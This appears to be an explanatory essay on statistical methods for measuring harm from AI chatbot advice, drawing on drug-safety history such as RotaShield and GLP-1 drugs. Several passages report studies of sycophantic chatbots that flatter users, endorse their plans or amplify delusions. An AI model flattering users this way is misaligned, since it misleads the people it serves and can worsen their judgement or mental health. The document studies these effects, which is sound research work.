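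The table shows how large the distortion can be in an invented population of a million adults where chatbots have no effect on anyone. People in distress have a 2% chance of a crisis during the year, and 40% of them ask a chatbot for advice. Everyone else has a 0.1% chance of a crisis, and 10% of them ask a chatbot for advice.

| | Chatbot users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 40,000 | 60,000 |
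| Crises among them | 800 | 1,200 |
| Other people | 90,000 | 810,000 |
| Crises among them | 90 | 810 |
| **Share of the whole group with a crisis** | **0.68%** | **0.23%** |

Chatbot users could have three times as many crises per person as non-users even if the chatbot caused none of them, because people already in distress may be more likely to use it. Comparing distressed users with distressed non-users would remove this difference, but only if researchers knew who was in distress before using the chatbot. If they measured distress afterwards, the comparison might hide some of the chatbot's harm, because bad advice can also cause distress.

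Reverse causation is a different problem, in which an illness that has already started drives the chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available all night. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* warns that heavy use may therefore be an early sign of psychosis instead of a cause. Researchers can reduce this error by ignoring any use that began after the first symptoms, though patients and families often struggle to say when those symptoms began. Causation can also run in both directions in the same person. Vanderbilt's clinicians mostly found chatbots amplifying existing symptoms, and those symptoms may have increased the use.

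A survey that Harvard Kennedy School summarized in early 2026 linked daily AI use to depressive symptoms, but a link at one point in time can't show which came first. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) followed some American adults from one survey wave to a later one between June 2024 and January 2025, using statistical weights to imitate a randomized trial. People who used AI several times a week or more later scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than people who used it less, with a 95% range from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher. So frequent use probably doesn't make the average adult much more depressed.

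That result is weak evidence about severe harm. If frequent use made one person in a thousand worse by 10 points, the average would rise by only 0.01 points. Of the 19,099 people in the first survey, 3,109 took the second, and anyone who had become very ill was probably less likely to return. The study also counted AI use at work and school, most of which has nothing to do with personal advice.

### How many of the cases the advice caused

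If researchers can compare like with like, they can calculate the relative risk, or RR, which is the rate of harm with AI advice divided by the rate among the same people without it. The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of cases among users that are in excess of what would have happened anyway:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The attributable fraction is x ÷ (b + x), where b is the background rate and x is the excess rate. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users would have a crisis without AI advice and 15 do with it. The 5 extra crises out of 15 give an attributable fraction of 33%. The relative risk is 1.5, and 0.5 ÷ 1.5 gives the same result. A relative risk of 1.1 gives an attributable fraction of 9%, and a relative risk of 2 gives 50%.

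The formula's result is only as accurate as the relative risk used in it. In the invented population above, users had three times as many crises for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the formula would attribute two-thirds of their crises to AI advice when the correct figure is zero.

Even a correct attributable fraction may not equal the probability that AI advice caused a particular person's crisis, partly because the fraction is an average. If all 5 extra crises occurred among people who talked to the chatbot through the night, the probability would be well above 33% for them and zero for everyone else.

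The average can also be too low, because advice that harms some people may help others. Suppose the chatbot prevented a crisis in 4 of the original 10 people. Only 6 of the 15 crises would then have happened anyway, so the advice caused the other 9, or 60%. If we don't know how many crises the advice prevented, the share it caused could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

This matters in court, where some American judges have looked for a relative risk above 2 on the reasoning that the exposure then "more likely than not" caused the illness. But a relative risk of 1.5 doesn't rule out that the advice probably caused the harm, because 33% is only the minimum probability that it did.

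In the extreme case, a chatbot prevents 4 of the 10 crises and causes 4 new ones. There are still 10, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, yet the advice caused 40% of the crises that occurred. A company that fixed the harmful replies and kept the helpful ones could prevent those 4. A randomized trial would not detect them either, because it compares totals. Researchers can look for groups in which the effect differs. Perlis and colleagues found no significant variation, but a sample of a few thousand people is too small to reveal a small group at high risk.

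AI advice can also cause harm that a yearly count doesn't show, by making a breakdown happen sooner. If a breakdown that would have happened in November happens in March of the same year instead, the count stays the same, but the person becomes ill eight months earlier.

### Compared with what?

"Without AI advice" can mean several alternatives, and the same advice can be harmful compared with one and beneficial compared with another.

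| Compared with | Question the comparison answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Does talking to the chatbot change anything? | Many people would have asked someone else |
| Web search | Are people worse off for switching from search? | Search engines now give AI answers too |
| A friend or relative | Does the chatbot replace better support? | Friends give bad advice too, and some people have nobody to ask |
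| A professional | Is the advice as good as expert care? | Many people can't get or afford an appointment |
| A safer chatbot | Did the company make a harmful design choice? | It can't show whether using any chatbot is harmful |

The psychologist Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that chatbots' effects on people and society should be measured against what those people would otherwise have done. He gives examples in which the choice of comparison changes the answer. In one experiment, 15 minutes with the older model GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone didn't reduce it. In another, people who explored crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up better informed than people who did no research, but no better informed than people who searched the web.

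Tappin mainly criticizes research on sycophancy, or flattery by chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel. In one of their experiments, however, they compared it with a chatbot instructed to regard the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Without the sycophantic AI, few people would have consulted such a harsh critic. The researchers also compared chatbots' replies with those of advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, but Tappin points out that a spouse or close friend might take the user's side more often than those people do.

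He is right about the first question, whether people are better or worse off for using chatbots, and the excess rate x depends on the answer. But a company usually chooses between versions of its chatbot, not between offering one and leaving users to ask friends or family. If it could easily have released a less flattering version, the extra harm from the flattering one was avoidable, and people would be right to blame the company for it, even if both versions do less harm than a bad friend.

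A second reply is that chatbots can change the alternatives available to the user. Tappin concedes part of this, noting that the friend you would have called may be busy with a bot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found some evidence for it in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with other people as those with a neutral chatbot, but rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. If this continued for years, comparing a chatbot with the user's friends as they are now would understate the harm, because the chatbot would already have made those friendships less satisfying.

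What the average user would have done without the AI may also be the wrong comparison for the people most at risk. A suicidal teenager might have told a parent, for example, even if most users would have watched television.

Tappin suggests studying what people do when they give up chatbots for a while. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of 625 regular ChatGPT users. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. People blocked for fourteen days became less lonely than those blocked for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the AI. The longer block had no significant effect on emotional state.

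This comparison comes close to the one Tappin wants, but the participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to help them. All had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might have refused to do. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the trial can't show what people in a crisis would do if they couldn't use it.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether human advisers flatter people as much as AI does. Participants were asked how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. GPT-5.5 endorsed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations and the human advisers in 47%. The chatbot was therefore more agreeable than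 a stranger, though a friend might be as agreeable as the chatbot.

The flattery had no detectable effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The 95% interval for the difference between GPT-5.5 and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. Also, more than a third of the people with a human adviser didn't believe they were talking to a human.

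### What the randomized trials found

Random assignment deals with both confounding by indication and reverse causation, because chance determines who gets the advice. This matters because people's condition beforehand strongly affects their condition afterwards. In a trial with 981 participants, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that earlier well-being predicted later well-being.

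The best-known medical trial used roughly the comparison Tappin recommends. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay home. Some used one of three language models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

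Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Users often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the reply. Testing a chatbot's answers without real users can therefore make its advice look much safer than it is. But nobody in the trial was ill, and people may describe their own chest pain more carefully than an invented patient's.

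Newer models might do better. The study closest to an updated trial is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which compares a basic chatbot with two that guide people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The experiment was offered to 5,960 American adults through a Google health app, and clinicians rated the medical safety of all three chatbots similarly high. But everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether AI advice is better or worse than the usual alternatives.

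In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. Even when the personal advice had high stakes, more than 60% reported following it.

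The earlier illustration of weekly injuries from ChatGPT's health advice assumed that 20% of users act on unsafe advice. Using 75.6% instead would raise the central estimate from 206 injuries a week to about 780. That is probably too high, because someone who followed only one sensible suggestion out of five could truthfully answer yes, and people may be more careful with advice that sounds dangerous. But 40%, the highest value in the illustration, no longer looks extreme.

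Following the advice didn't leave people better or worse off on average. Right after the conversation, those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on a combined well-being score, but the difference disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, about 6–8% of people moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or became noticeably worse. Without a control group, a reporter could easily have blamed the chatbot for more than a hundred of these cases.

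Advice could have made 3 in every 100 people worse without producing a statistically significant result. If the nine groups were the same size, about 256 people were in the control group and 2,046 in the advice groups. With groups of that size, and 7% of people getting worse without advice, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 3.3 percentage points in either direction.

Luettgau and colleagues also made the advice safer than usual. They told participants to treat it with caution, and a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Keeping these replies in would have been unethical, but they were the ones most likely to hurt someone. Because the control group also used a chatbot, the trial measured the effect of discussing a problem with AI, not of using AI at all.

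The third trial is the sycophancy research that Tappin criticizes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. The sycophantic chatbot was about as agreeable as commercial models at the time, including GPT-4o. Its users rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than users of the other chatbot did, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends.

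Those are large effects for one short conversation, but they are based on what people said right afterwards that they would do. Nobody checked whether they apologized. Some participants may have been in the right. Without a group that used no AI, it isn't clear how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic.

A newer experiment includes the missing comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either talked to an AI or decided without one. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to the AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard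 deviations. They should have ended up further apart if flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favor. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the AI also made people slightly more accurate.

Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. Their explanation is that users discount the flattery they expect but still learn something from the facts. Making the AI even more sycophantic reduced how much it brought people together, but still didn't push them further apart than having no conversation.

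The two trials can both be right because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues show that a more flattering chatbot makes people more stubborn than a critical one does, while Conlon and Schwardmann show that a typical flattering chatbot doesn't necessarily make people more extreme than no chatbot. People are also less attached to an investment in an experiment than to their side of a family quarrel or, especially, to a delusion that a chatbot has encouraged for eight weeks.

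### Why trials miss rare harm

If AI advice doubled the risk of a first episode of psychosis, the rate would rise from a background of 26.6 per 100,000 person-years to 53.2. Luettgau and colleagues' trial followed a total of 2,302 people for three weeks, or about 133 person-years. In a trial that size, researchers would expect 0.035 cases if the advice had no effect and 0.07 if it doubled everyone's risk, so they would almost certainly see none either way.

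The person-years needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference are roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ is the rate without AI advice and r₂ is the rate with it. Each group would need about 88,000 people for a year to detect a doubling, and 6.2 million to detect a 10% increase. Even a trial that large could miss the harm if it excluded people with a history of mental illness, which an ethics committee might well require.

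### Starting from the people who were harmed

A case-control study needs far fewer people because it begins with the harm. Researchers find people who have had, for example, a first psychotic episode, choose similar people who haven't, and compare the two groups' earlier use of chatbots. Suppose 150 of 500 patients had used a chatbot heavily, compared with 100 of 500 people in the comparison group. The odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when the harm is rare, is:

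(150 ÷ 350) ÷ (100 ÷ 400) = 1.71

The 95% range is about 1.3 to 2.3, so 1,000 people would be enough to detect an effect that a trial would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect. If the association is causal, the attributable fraction among heavy users is 42%.

The design requires a comparison group from the same population as the patients, and researchers have to adjust for whatever makes some people more likely both to become ill and to use chatbots. They also have to measure use equally well in both groups. A patient's family may have read months of transcripts while nobody has looked at the healthy person's phone, so chat logs from both groups would be better than memory. The illness may also have caused the heavy use, rather than the reverse. If 30 of the 150 patients began using the chatbot heavily only after their first symptoms, they should count as unexposed, and the odds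 ratio falls to 1.26.

There seems to be no published case-control study of harm from chatbot advice. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* compares several groups of patients, all of them psychotic, so it can't show whether chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis.

A self-controlled case series includes only people who were harmed and compares each person's periods of heavy use with their other periods. For example, 200 people might each have one psychotic episode during a year that includes two months of heavy chatbot use. If 60 episodes begin during heavy use and 140 during the other ten months, the rate ratio is (60 ÷ 2) ÷ (140 ÷ 10), or about 2.1. Genes, sex and childhood can't explain the difference because they don't change from month to month.

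Sleep, drug use and employment may change at the same time as chatbot use. The woman whose delusions returned when she went back to ChatGPT had also stopped her antipsychotic, and researchers using this method would attribute her relapse to the chatbot unless they accounted for her medication. The standard version also assumes that the harm doesn't affect later exposure. But a hospital stay may interrupt someone's chatbot use, and suicide ends it, so studying deaths requires a modified method.

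The design works best for sudden harms, such as an overdose soon after the user asks a chatbot about doses. It requires dated chat logs linked to medical records, and nobody seems to have used it to study chatbots yet.

### Bans, outages and new models

Sometimes many people lose or gain access to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to their health. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment by comparing the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that kept its access:

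effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group)

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month from the end of March 2023, which let researchers compare people who lost access with people who kept it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France. Among Italians affiliated with an organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Tools for getting around the ban became more popular, so some of the Italians counted as having lost access were probably still using ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same ban using French and Portuguese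 programmers for comparison, but like the first paper, it is about software rather than harm.

Italy's ChatGPT ban would have been a weak test of severe harm. Italy has very roughly 4,000 suicides a year, or 330 a month, and chance alone can move a monthly total by about 36. If 5% of Italians used ChatGPT and it doubled their risk of suicide, a perfectly effective ban would have prevented only about 16 deaths in a month. A ban today would affect many more users, but they could also switch to another chatbot more easily.

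*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* uses Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 to describe how users relied on the chatbot, but it doesn't measure how many were harmed. Researchers could check whether overdoses or emergency visits changed during the outage, provided that users didn't switch to another chatbot. An outage of a few hours would be too short to study delusions that take weeks to develop.

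Releasing or withdrawing a model makes a lasting change to what people use, but the effect on harm is hard to isolate. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that many of its cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but acknowledges that the study can't establish cause. ChatGPT was gaining users throughout that period, and no similar group kept using the old model. Withdrawing a model may itself distress people who are attached to it, so a rise in crises afterwards wouldn't show that the old model had been protecting them.

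Companies could create the missing comparison group by giving a new model to a randomly chosen group of users first. One percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people, roughly the number needed to detect a 10% difference in first episodes of psychosis over a year. This would compare two models rather than AI advice with no AI advice, and the company would still have to find out which users became ill.

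## What drug-safety signal detection can and cannot show

Trials, case-control studies and staggered releases need data that outsiders rarely have. Drug regulators often start with only a collection of spontaneous reports and no reliable count of the people who took the drug, so they compare the mix of reports across products, a method called disproportionality analysis. If delusions make up a much larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about other products, the difference needs investigating.

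Here is an invented database of 500 reports about chatbots:

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Other products | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

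PRR = (30 ÷ 100) ÷ (40 ÷ 400) = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

ROR = (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (40 ÷ 360) ≈ 3.9

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number we would expect if the product and the harm had nothing to do with each other. Delusions make up 14% of the whole database, so we would expect 14 among product A's 100 reports:

IC = log₂(30 ÷ 14) ≈ 1.1

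An IC of 0 means that there are exactly as many reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many.

None of these formulas include the number of users. Product A's delusion reports and its other reports come from the same users, so dividing one by the other cancels out the number of users. It also cancels out anything else that multiplies all of A's reports equally, such as a greater general tendency among its users to report problems. But the ROR equals the relative rate of delusions only if other harms are equally common among users of A and users of the other products, and any tendency to report delusions more readily than other harms is equally strong in both groups.

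If those conditions fail, the safer product can look worse. Suppose product A and its competitors each had 50 million person-years of use. A would then have 0.6 delusion reports per million person-years, and the competitors would have 0.8. A's PRR would still be 3.0, because it has so few reports about anything else. If the company halved A's other harms, the PRR would rise to 4.6 even if the number of delusions stayed the same.

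### Thresholds and small counts

Analysts call a result a signal when it passes a conventional threshold:

| Measure | Usual threshold | Product A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.0, with a chi-square of 25 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% range above 1, and at least 3 reports | 3.9 (2.3–6.6) |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% range above 0 | 1.1 (lower end 0.5) |

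Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if product and harm were unrelated. Product A passes all three tests easily. However, an analyst who checks 1,000 harmless combinations of product and event against a 95% range will find about 25 signals by chance. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which didn't handle this problem adequately.

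Small counts cause a different problem. If the expected number of reports is 0.01, a single report is 100 times the expected number, and it could easily be a coincidence or a typing error. Bayesian methods start from the assumption that the product and the event are unrelated, and they give up that assumption only gradually as reports come in. This pulls extreme ratios toward 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* uses a simple version that adds 0.5 to both numbers:

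| Reports | Expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | Lower end of the IC's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 14 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The single report no longer counts as a signal, three reports do, and product A's result barely changes.

### What distorts the ratios

Publicity can create a signal by itself. If a lawsuit had raised the number of delusion reports about product A from 15 to 30, the PRR would have risen from 1.8 to 3.0 with no change in the advice. The effect can also spread to similar products. Cutroneo and colleagues report that the withdrawal of one statin, cerivastatin, affected reports of muscle breakdown for the others. They add that recent studies have found publicity less important for signal detection than people once thought. An analyst can check for the effect by recalculating the PRR month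 by month to see whether it jumped after the news.

The Weber effect, an early peak in reports about a new drug, is also contested. Cutroneo and colleagues put the peak in the first 18 months after approval but say it doesn't necessarily apply to all drugs. Even a large peak would not change the PRR if every kind of report rose by the same proportion. The peak distorts the PRR when the mix of reports changes, for instance if people report a new chatbot's strangest behavior first and its routine mistakes later.

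A heavily reported event can hide a signal for another event, which is called masking. If lawyers submitted 400 reports that product A had invented court cases, delusions would fall from 30% of A's reports to 6%, and the PRR would fall from 3.0 to 0.6. Many delusion reports about a competitor would also lower A's PRR, because they would raise the share of delusion reports among the products A is compared with. The usual remedy is to repeat the analysis without the dominant event or product.

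Duplicate reports are also common, and dramatic cases are more likely than others to be reported several times, for example by a relative, a journalist and a lawyer. If product A's 30 delusion reports described only 12 people, and no other report was a duplicate, the correct PRR would be 1.5.

Confounding by indication affects reports as well as studies. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs attract reports of it. Comparing a diabetes drug only with other diabetes drugs reduces this bias but can hide a real danger. For example, a cancer drug that damages the heart may not stand out when compared with other cancer drugs that do the same.

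For these reasons, a higher ratio doesn't mean a more dangerous product. Researchers who compared disproportionality measures with relative risks from proper studies found only weak to moderate correlations. In many published analyses, researchers nevertheless treat a signal as proof of cause or use it to rank drugs. Some specialists call this habit "pharmacovigilance syndrome."

### RotaShield: fifteen reports of a real danger

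RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children. Before vaccines, the virus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, most of them in low-income countries, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The United States licensed the vaccine on August 31, 1998.

In the RotaShield trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who got a placebo, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. As a precaution, the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect. *Rotavirus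 vaccination and intussusception* adds that the national Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) was given a special search term for it.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (July 1999) reported that VAERS had 15 cases of intussusception by July 7, 1999. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by then, according to a 1999 CDC press release. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* points out that 15 cases may have been no more than coincidence would produce. Unvaccinated infants had about 45 cases per 100,000 infant-years, so we would expect about 13 cases by coincidence within a week of 1.5 million doses.

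But VAERS, like similar systems, misses many cases, so receiving about as many reports as expected cases was already worrying. Early follow-up found 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, seven times the usual rate. At that rate, about 90 cases would have occurred within a week of a dose, and the 15 reports would have covered at most a sixth of them.

On July 16 the CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the RotaShield vaccine, though it didn't yet know whether the vaccine had caused the reported cases of intussusception. The CDC's press release, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, noted that the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do American infants little harm.

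A national case-control study then confirmed the danger. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives an estimated excess of about 1 case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. The risk was highest three to seven days after the first dose, at more than 30 times the usual level. At the estimated rate, the trials would have been expected to produce only one extra case. The five cases they found had all followed a second or third dose, so some may have been coincidences.

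The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on October 15, 1999. By then, confirmed cases had risen from 15 to 101. Few infants can have received the vaccine after July, so most of the additional cases had probably occurred before the warning and were reported after it. The withdrawal also did harm by delaying rotavirus vaccination in the rest of the world. In a country where the virus killed many children, a vaccine with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a usually treatable blockage could still have saved lives.

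### GLP-1 drugs: reports that larger studies didn't support

GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as liraglutide (sold as Saxenda) and semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, began to review them after Iceland's regulator flagged reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury. The EMA (2023) had found about 150 such reports, from more than 20 million patient-years of use.

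The reporting rate was 0.75 per 100,000 patient-years. The worldwide rate of death by suicide is 12 times as high, and suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. The reports were therefore compatible with almost any effect of the drugs, including none.

As with RotaShield, the trials had contained a hint of harm. Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, note that 9 of 3,384 people on liraglutide had reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 2 of 1,941 on placebo. The ratio of 2.6 is close to RotaShield's 2.3, but these counts included only what patients happened to mention. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality* describes an analysis of 5,325 trial participants, apparently the same people, who were all asked about suicide in a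 standard questionnaire. It found suicidal thoughts in 1.0% of both groups.

Several teams calculated reporting odds ratios. *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used American reports, Schoretsanitis and colleagues used the World Health Organization's database, and *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* used the European database.

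| Reports | Drug | Event | Compared with | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | All GLP-1 drugs | Suicide or self-injury | Other drugs | 0.16 |
| WHO | Semaglutide | Suicidal thoughts | Other drugs | 1.45 |
| WHO | Semaglutide | Suicidal thoughts | Dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug | 5.56 |
| WHO | Semaglutide | Completed suicide | Other drugs | 0.10 |
| European | Semaglutide | Suicidal events | Dulaglutide, a GLP-1 drug | 2.05 |
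| European | Semaglutide | Suicidal events | Liraglutide | 0.51 |

The 1.45 met the usual thresholds for a signal, and Schoretsanitis and colleagues called for urgent clarification. It was based on 94 reports of suicidal thoughts, compared with about 65 expected from the rest of the database. They collected the data eight weeks after the European review began, so publicity may explain some of the roughly 29 extra reports. When they left out patients who also took antidepressants, the result no longer met their criteria.

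The ratio of 0.10 is likewise no reason to think that semaglutide prevents nine in ten suicides. It means that the database contained 6 completed suicides among users of the drug where about 60 would be expected. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that an unusually low ratio may only mean that people report the event less often. Masking may also contribute, because stomach and bowel complaints dominate reports about these drugs.

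The ratios can disagree even more when there are few cases. For liraglutide and completed suicide, the WHO database gave an ROR of 0.18. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, a study of American reports about anti-obesity drugs, found 18.1, about a hundred times as high, but warns that this estimate came from very few cases.

Regulators settled the question with other kinds of evidence. The FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 107,910 participants in total, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior. It also used insurance claims to compare 1.16 million people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. In January 2026 it asked the manufacturers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the suicide warning from their labels.

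The European regulator had already decided in April 2024 that the evidence didn't support a causal link and that labels needed no change, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024). Australia's regulator, the TGA, instead aligned the warnings about suicidal thoughts across the whole class. The TGA's advisers had found too little evidence of a link but wanted the labels to be consistent, according to the Australian Medical Association's *TGA safety warning on weight-loss drugs*, so a warning on a label doesn't always mean that the regulator's experts think the evidence supports it.

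Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, still found a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 2.69 for semaglutide compared with tirzepatide, a newer drug. The 2023 review covered semaglutide but not tirzepatide, so publicity about the review could account for some of the gap. Scavone and colleagues say their results don't contradict the regulators' conclusions.

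Some uncertainty remains about the people at greatest risk, because trials typically exclude patients who are already suicidal and the FDA's insurance study included only people with diabetes. Clearing the drugs of one suspected harm also doesn't rule out others. In November 2026 the FDA ordered a new warning for GLP-1 drugs about a possible risk of vision loss, according to Euronews' *FDA orders safety warnings for GLP-1 drugs over vision loss risk* (2026).

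The two histories differ mainly in the kind of harm. Intussusception is rare and sudden, doctors can confirm it with a scan, and parents know the date of the vaccination. Suicidal thoughts are common, develop gradually and have many causes. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend spontaneous reports for harms like intussusception and health records for common conditions such as heart attacks. By one estimate, health records could have revealed the heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib about four years before spontaneous reports did. Bromide poisoning after a chat with ChatGPT is more like intussusception, but psychosis and suicide are much more like the GLP-1 case.

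### Product, event, dose and comparison

To build the two-by-two table for chatbots, an analyst has to decide what counts as a product. A semaglutide injection sold in March is the same as one sold in June, but "ChatGPT" is the name of a service that switches between models and changes every few weeks. Pooling all the versions can hide a problem with one of them. Suppose a chatbot has twelve monthly versions, with 100 reports about each. If delusions make up 10% of the reports for eleven versions and 30% for the other, they make up 11.7% of the chatbot's reports overall. If they also make up 10% of reports about other products, the bad version has a PRR of 3.0, while the chatbot as a whole has a PRR of 1.2.

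Separating the reports by model version leaves few for each one. It is also hard to do, because most users don't know which version they were talking to, and a delusion that grew over eight weeks may have involved two or three. The signal may also come too late. In the data on self-driving cars that Abraham and colleagues used, incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. In that time, a chatbot company with monthly releases would have released five or six new versions.

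Signal detection needs a standard code for each type of event. Drug regulators use a medical dictionary called MedDRA. The suicide category that Scavone and colleagues searched was made up of 14 MedDRA terms, from "suicidal ideation" to "intentional overdose". MedDRA would work for psychosis or poisoning, but it has no obvious place for a lost lawsuit or a bad investment. Abraham and colleagues had a language model sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of harm and cause, using categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository. Those categories cover AI failures of every kind, so psychosis and an unnecessary trip to the doctor could fall into the same one.

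Dose is easier to record for AI chatbots than for drugs, but harder to define. Only 41 of the 107 semaglutide reports in the WHO database gave the dose, even though drug doses have standard units. Chat logs record the exact number and length of a user's messages, but nobody knows whether the dose that matters is hours of use, the number of flattering replies or the length of a single conversation.

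The choice of comparison set may matter most. The AI Incident Database includes self-driving cars and deepfakes, and delusions will make up a larger share of any chatbot's reports than of theirs. Other general-purpose chatbots would be a fairer comparison. Companion apps probably attract lonelier users, so including them could make ChatGPT look safer than it is.

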